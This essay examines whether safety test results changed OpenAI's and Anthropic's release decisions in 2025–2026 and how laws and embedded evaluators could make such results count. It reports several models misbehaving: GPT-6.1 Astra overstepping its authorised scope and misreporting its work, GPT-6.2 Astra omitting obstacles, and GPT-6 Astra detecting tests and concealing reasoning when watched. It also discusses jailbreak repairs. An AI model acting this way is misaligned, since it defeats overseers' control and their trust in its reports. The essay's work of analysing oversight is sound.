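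Waiting was also relatively easy for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. But it made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show off new products.

The poor results almost certainly caused OpenAI to change its plan. It is much less certain that the same results would have stopped a launch in a quieter month, or if OpenAI had no recent flagship model on sale. OpenAI did not publish the standard that the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't check whether it had changed.

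Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay, while Engadget called it a cancellation. OpenAI abandoned that version but kept the underlying model for later releases. It planned to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

### How independent experts saw the decision

The day after the announcement, three academics gave their views in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. All three approved of the decision, and two didn't want such decisions left to the companies alone.

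Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short. But he wanted to know how OpenAI had reached its decision, and noted that it had not publicly explained what it meant by "scope" and "authorisation". He also thought such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also warned that testing one agent alone may not predict how a group will behave. But he acknowledged that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. That weakens his comparison, because people know roughly what happens when brakes fail.

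Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, saw the decision as one small step. He thought governments needed to set enforceable limits and that slowing down was irrelevant.

Barez said that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released instead of GPT-6.1 Astra, gives his concern some support. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two problems that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles. OpenAI evidently considered the remaining problem small enough to release the model, but it published no threshold, so outsiders can't see how it decided.

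### Safeguards repaired before launch

Most changes made in response to evaluation results are probably much smaller than these. For example, a tester finds a way around a safeguard, the developer blocks it, and the launch goes ahead.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated attacks to search for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to help with many different forbidden requests. It then improved its defences against the ones it found. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says the company also reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked, and ran new automated attacks to look for others. Outside testers can prompt repairs too, as SecureBio did with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

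Repairs of particular jailbreaks give the strongest evidence that a result caused a change, because a developer can't repair a jailbreak without knowing about it and the repair usually has no other cause. Delays are weaker evidence because they could have many causes.

It is harder to tell how much the repairs achieve. A fix for one jailbreak may not block a slightly reworded version, so it matters how the repaired model handles new attacks as well as old ones. Repairs also depend on the problem being small enough to fix in the time available. If a company always repairs what it can by the launch date and then launches, its tests improve the safeguards but never change whether or when it releases the model.

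### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes delays with different causes, which some reports treat as one. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks, moving it from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no length for the delay to releases. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports the two delays separately.

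Only one of these cases, a release delay, followed from a finding about safeguards. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote.

The wording suggests that the standard rises with the model's abilities. A classifier that stops 95% of attacks might be good enough to justify releasing one model but not its more capable successor, because each attack that gets through would do more harm.

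This looks like a clear case of a safeguard evaluation changing release dates, but it is hard to examine. In this passage, Amodei doesn't name any models, state the standard, or give the classifiers' scores. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. An outsider can't tell which launches would have happened without the pause.

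Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It may have done so in response to an evaluation result or to give itself time to obtain one.

The pre-training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and to improve the data and training environments that shape a model's behaviour. Mathur reports that Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

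Earlier in November, Anthropic had told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research, and METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. WPXI mentions METR's estimate alongside the delay. These findings may have influenced the decision, but Amodei presented the delay as a way of holding the company to a higher standard, and nothing published shows that Anthropic would have kept pre-training in November if METR's estimate had been different.

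### Waiting in order to test

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for a second time in July 2025. The release had been planned for that month, but Sam Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to Silicon UK. He said he didn't know how long this would take.

The case for waiting was strong because, as Altman said, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Evidence that arrived after the release would have come too late to change the decision.

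The delay suggests that OpenAI thought a bad result was possible and would matter, since a company that is sure to release has less reason to wait. But it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a bad result. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said the team wanted a model to be proud of "along every axis", so OpenAI may also have used the time to improve performance.

### What companies choose to make public

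Almost all the evidence about these cases comes from the companies themselves, and holding back a model can improve a company's reputation. Anthropic decided not to release the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

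Amodei drew on that kind of record in his reply to Calvin, listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Even if accurate, the list doesn't show how often Anthropic decided the other way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances.

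Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball concludes that a long document is not necessarily complete.

Releases that went ahead despite a bad result are much harder to find. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the public learned of them only because users ran into problems with the model after its release. Without those problems, OpenAI would have had little reason to disclose the doubts.

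Suppose a company gets ten bad results, acts on five and ignores five. It publicises four of the results it acted on, and outsiders learn about one it ignored. The public record then shows that the company acted on four of five bad results, or 80%, when it actually acted on half. Someone using the 80% figure would value the test in the worked example at about 3.8, when it is worth 2.35.

The bias sometimes works against the companies. Some changes stay hidden because a developer fixed the problem before announcing a release date, or didn't want to alarm customers and investors. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet became public through a news report three months later. Companies also publish unflattering findings. thezvi doubts that the tests or any audit of them would have much force, but finds that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often reveal things that are embarrassing for the company,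 alarming, or both.

### A rough count

Developers publish results for each model but not a list of the releases that those results changed. For example, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. The assessment may have determined that decision, since a worse result might have required more protections, or it may have confirmed what Anthropic would have done anyway.

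OpenAI and Anthropic made or planned roughly 25 to 40 frontier releases between January 2025 and November 2026, depending on whether smaller models and updates are counted. Results visibly changed the release date or who could use the model in four named cases: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. These make up between 10% and 16% of the releases. Including the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent raises the share to between 15% and 24%. The launches that Anthropic postponed in November would raise both figures further, but Anthropic hasn't said how many there were.

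These percentages leave out the many small repairs to safeguards, and they don't measure how willing the companies are to act. Measuring that would require knowing how many results were bad enough to warrant a change, which only the companies know. Three of the four named cases date from 2026. Companies may be more responsive now, but their models have also become more dangerous and the public is paying much closer attention.

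| Case | Finding | Plan before it | What the company did | Did a test result cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Concern about biological weapons, then reassuring tests | Release within days | Tested for almost a week, then released | Very likely |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026 | Cyber safeguards too weak for general release, no test named | Not published | Limited access to partners in cyber defence | Probably, but no specific result to check |
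| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical cyber capability, first possible and then confirmed | Release at an unannounced date, under a framework requiring stronger safeguards at Critical | Delayed release, strengthened safeguards, restricted cyber features | Very likely for the restrictions, partly for the delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on staying within scope and reporting its work | Release in October | Shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Very likely, with recent incidents adding pressure |
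| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio found a weakness in how an early version refused requests | Release with the existing refusals | Corrected the weakness before launch | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's frontier launches, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Dates not published | Pushed back some launches | Likely, on Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | None announced | Release that week | Delayed it to run more tests | No |
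| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Continue training | Paused some training and secured its systems | No, a real incident did |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run, November 2026 | None cited | Start in November | Moved the start to January | No, on Anthropic's account |

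## How laws and outside evaluators can make results count

In all of these cases, the company decided for itself what to do about the result. An outside body can change that by taking over the decision, penalizing the company for ignoring a bad result, or showing the result to people who can react to it.

### How each approach changes the calculation

In the worked example, a developer that bears only 20% of the harm ignores a flag, so everyone's combined loss stays at 10 per model.

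When a regulator takes over the decision, the choice depends on the regulator's losses instead of the developer's. If the regulator counts all of the harm and the full loss from delay, it requires safeguards after a flag and allows the release after a clean result, which lowers the combined loss to 5.3. But a regulator's losses can be lopsided too, because the public blames officials much more readily for a disaster than for a late product. A regulator that counted the loss from delay as 1 instead of 10 would require safeguards even after a clean result. The combined loss would then be 12, which is worse than if nobody had tested.

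A penalty leaves the choice with the developer but raises its loss from releasing a flagged model. After a flag, the safeguards prevent 37.6 units of harm on average, of which the developer would have borne about 7.5. The safeguards cost it 10, so an expected penalty above 2.5 would change its choice. If only one breach in four leads to a fine, the fine must exceed about 10. If a fixed launch date also raises the cost of delay to 30, the fine must exceed about 90.

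Penalties for ignoring bad results can also discourage testing. A developer that tests and acts on the flags expects to lose 2.4, mostly on safeguards, while one that never tests expects to lose 2.0 and can't be penalized for ignoring a flag. So a law that imposes these penalties also has to require the tests. Liability for actual harm is less likely to discourage testing, provided courts don't treat a company that knew about a danger much more harshly than one that avoided finding out.

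When results are public, a customer or a government may be able to act on one that the developer would ignore, and their reactions can affect the developer. If customers who heard about an ignored flag took away business worth more than 2.5, the developer's choice would change, just as it would with the fine.

### What current laws require after a bad result

The European Union comes closest to making deployment and mitigation decisions itself. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can request mitigations if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses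 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a bad result in a company's own tests doesn't automatically stop a launch. But companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must set criteria for acceptable risk, compare each model with them, and go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. This amounts to an if-then commitment backed by a regulator, although each company writes its own criteria and signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

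The EU rules have already brought information to a regulator. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. It contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped to handle similar events.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly makes companies keep their own promises. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. If the framework requires a delay after a certain result, ignoring that result breaks the law, but SB 53 doesn't require any response to a result that the framework doesn't. A company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change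 and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine could hardly outweigh the cost of delaying a flagship model, so SB 53 probably works more through publicity than through fines.

New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough evaluation result would have legally barred release. The final version dropped the prohibition and moved close to California's approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. An auditor can catch a company that ran a weaker test than it promised, but a company that follows a lenient framework can still pass.

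The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements with outside evaluators are a way to meet its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. So a voluntary agreement can bring more scrutiny, but it doesn't require a company to act on what the evaluators find.

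| Arrangement | Must anyone act on a bad result? | Public enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can request a restriction or withdrawal | No fine or forced withdrawal apparent |
| EU Code of Practice | A signatory must not go ahead if the risk fails its own criteria | None apparent |
| California, SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's own framework requires | No penalty apparent |
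| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An audit does not decide a release | None apparent |
| White House Accord | No | Not legally enforceable |

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei's September plan would have these evaluators check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

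Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff in October 2026. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

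METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* places SecureBio in the lowest of three tiers, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Johnson describes METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as all having "employee-like access", but only METR had it at the time of the October announcement.

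METR may still be unable to publish all the information readers need. In a separate project, it spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster.

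That report may be an example of publicity influencing a company. METR published it on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, then said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for automated research. Five days after the report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The outside pressure might have hastened that announcement, but McCandlish had already said on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

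OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower assignments. thezvi points out that they have no access to the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo's six-person team has four months. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm. Transluce can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

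A second Transluce assessment, intended for early 2027, would cover how evaluation results inform OpenAI's release decisions. Outsiders have been unable to see this process. If Transluce can publish its findings, readers could learn which results OpenAI treated as reasons to hold a model back and which it only noted.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see these arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise and worry that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information with outside safety collaborators. They may have a grievance, but they also know how OpenAI handles these exchanges.

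Anthropic compares its arrangement with embedded evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A larger team would help with that, but the evaluators, whom the company chose, could still only warn the company or the public. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it does.

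A company can release a model despite such a warning. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The podcast's brief retelling leaves out the safeguards OpenAI had added by then. Still, nobody who had doubts about the model could make OpenAI resolve them before launch.

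### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

At a government summit in November 2024, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests, saying that nothing verified whether companies were following their voluntary plans. He added that the tests had to stay "flexible", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* reports that in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that present unacceptable risks, and compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines.

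His November 2026 proposal extends that power to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or a commercial release if the risk was unacceptable, as Mathur describes. He also wants the law to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

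The proposal uses all three approaches. The blocking power takes the decision away from companies, and embedded evaluators make results visible. According to passages quoted by thezvi, companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they complied with the new rules. In June, Anthropic had also proposed civil penalties that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Unlike a fixed fine, such penalties would not become trivial as a company grows.

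Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in research to improve later models. The wait would give testers time to produce a result before the company relies on the model, though it wouldn't by itself determine what the company does. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. That would be long enough for many automated tests, but much too short for a trial like the eight-week study of laboratory novices.

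He considered slowing AI development by limiting computing power for research, but prefers to block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for improving safeguards. According to Johnson, he suggested that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI) determine when a pause is warranted. The decision would then rest with a body that doesn't lose sales if a model is late. It would matter a great deal whether the law required CAISI to block a model after a specified result or only allowed it to.

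### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The progress he has in mind includes a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a set of test text. OpenAI measures perplexity on parts of its internal code that it has kept out of training.

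The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* sets out the abilities that OpenAI saw as the figure fell. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, each figure also corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct next token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
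| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. The best argument for his proposal is that a limit on perplexity could stop developers before they reach abilities nobody has anticipated, while a capability threshold works only if somebody has thought of the capability and built a test for it.

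The drawback of perplexity is that it doesn't measure what a model can do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, that perplexity doesn't map directly onto particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable. An independent body could hold a common set of test text, and the limits could include other measures, as Pachocki suggests. Otherwise a company could stay within its perplexity limit while making the model much more dangerous through later training.

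Altman backed the proposal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and initial coverage reported no other developer agreeing. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not the proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). No one is therefore obliged to act on a score yet. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as good enough monitoring. Otherwise, each could declare that it had reached the milestone just as its next model reached the limit.

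### Whether regulators could use the power well

Regulators may know too little to make these decisions. The podcast discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions CAISI's $10 million budget and how heavily everyone relies on METR. An agency with that budget would struggle to examine several frontier developers at once. Amodei proposes licensing outside organisations, but this creates a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay the testers. A regulator could instead assign the testers and charge the developers for the work.

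A regulator's test can also be useful even if it is worse than the best developer's. Suppose it catches only half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. In the worked example, requiring safeguards after each flag would still reduce everyone's combined losses by 0.8 per model compared with a developer that ignores every result. The benefit would disappear if the false-alarm rate rose above about 39%. But if the developer already acted on its own better test, which was worth 4.7, basing the decision on the regulator's test instead would make things worse. Regulators therefore have the strongest case for taking over the decision when developers disregard their own results. A law could also let the regulator add safeguards but not remove those that a developer's own test calls for.

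Lawmakers may set a threshold in the wrong place. In comments on a draft California report, LawAI accepted that any threshold is partly arbitrary, as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour could as easily be 66, but still considered thresholds necessary for tailoring rules. That is a good defence of a threshold that is slightly too high or low, but not of one based on the wrong measure, as Anthropic's early trigger for self-copying apparently was. Legislators could put the duty to test and the power to block in the statute, and let an agency revise the thresholds before each round of testing.

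Companies can also comply only on paper. thezvi doubts that any requirements for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming them, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep the documents separate, such as wanting its own policy to go further than the law, but SB 53 then enforces only the legal document. Embedded evaluators could compare either document with what the staff do, and a regulator could rerun a sample of the tests.

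Mandatory testing also has to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues' standard would rule out an expensive trial where a cheaper one is equally informative. Requiring tests would also be wasteful for models so unlikely to be dangerous that even a test flagging them wouldn't justify safeguards. Laws can exempt most such models by applying only above a certain level of computing power or revenue.

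The burden also includes delay. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as Anthropic's six-week postponement. It would probably do less damage to each company's competitive position, because its American rivals would have to wait as well. A company's own promise can't make rivals wait but a law can, so a company might sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't adopt alone.

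Some suspect that large developers support testing requirements out of self-interest. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Expensive tests could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller competitors. That risk is a reason to limit the requirements to the most capable models and to keep developers from choosing their own examiners. The tests could still be useful, since a rule that benefits a large company can also stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

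### Rivals in other countries

American rules wouldn't bind a developer that trains and uses its models in China. Trump has argued for lighter rules partly because China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and guarding model weights. American developers would then have more time to be careful.

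Mathur reports that the lead over Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. If every new model had to wait 60 to 90 days and each wait delayed progress by its full length, the lead would last for two to six generations of models. In practice it should last longer, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The estimate still shows that a lead can absorb some delays but not an indefinite series of them.

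A deal with China would make that limit less important. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Amodei's September essay combines restrictions on Chinese development with a proposed agreement, under which both countries would test models before release and limit how fast AI improves itself. These aims may conflict, since chip restrictions could make China less willing to cooperate. The New Indian Express cites a preprint that models the race mathematically. In the scenario where the leader slows down and the follower speeds up, the follower stops racing because it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not because it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous results with China could do more to bring about an agreement than another export ban.

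Each country would also have to check that the other was keeping its promises. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where an AI is answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China and the United States would have to let each other's inspectors, or a trusted third party, into their most secretive companies.

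Domestic rules can do some good without such an agreement. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that put their models on the European market. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from a test run by OpenAI, an American company, so a rule that had made OpenAI secure the test properly would have prevented the damage regardless of what Chinese developers were doing.
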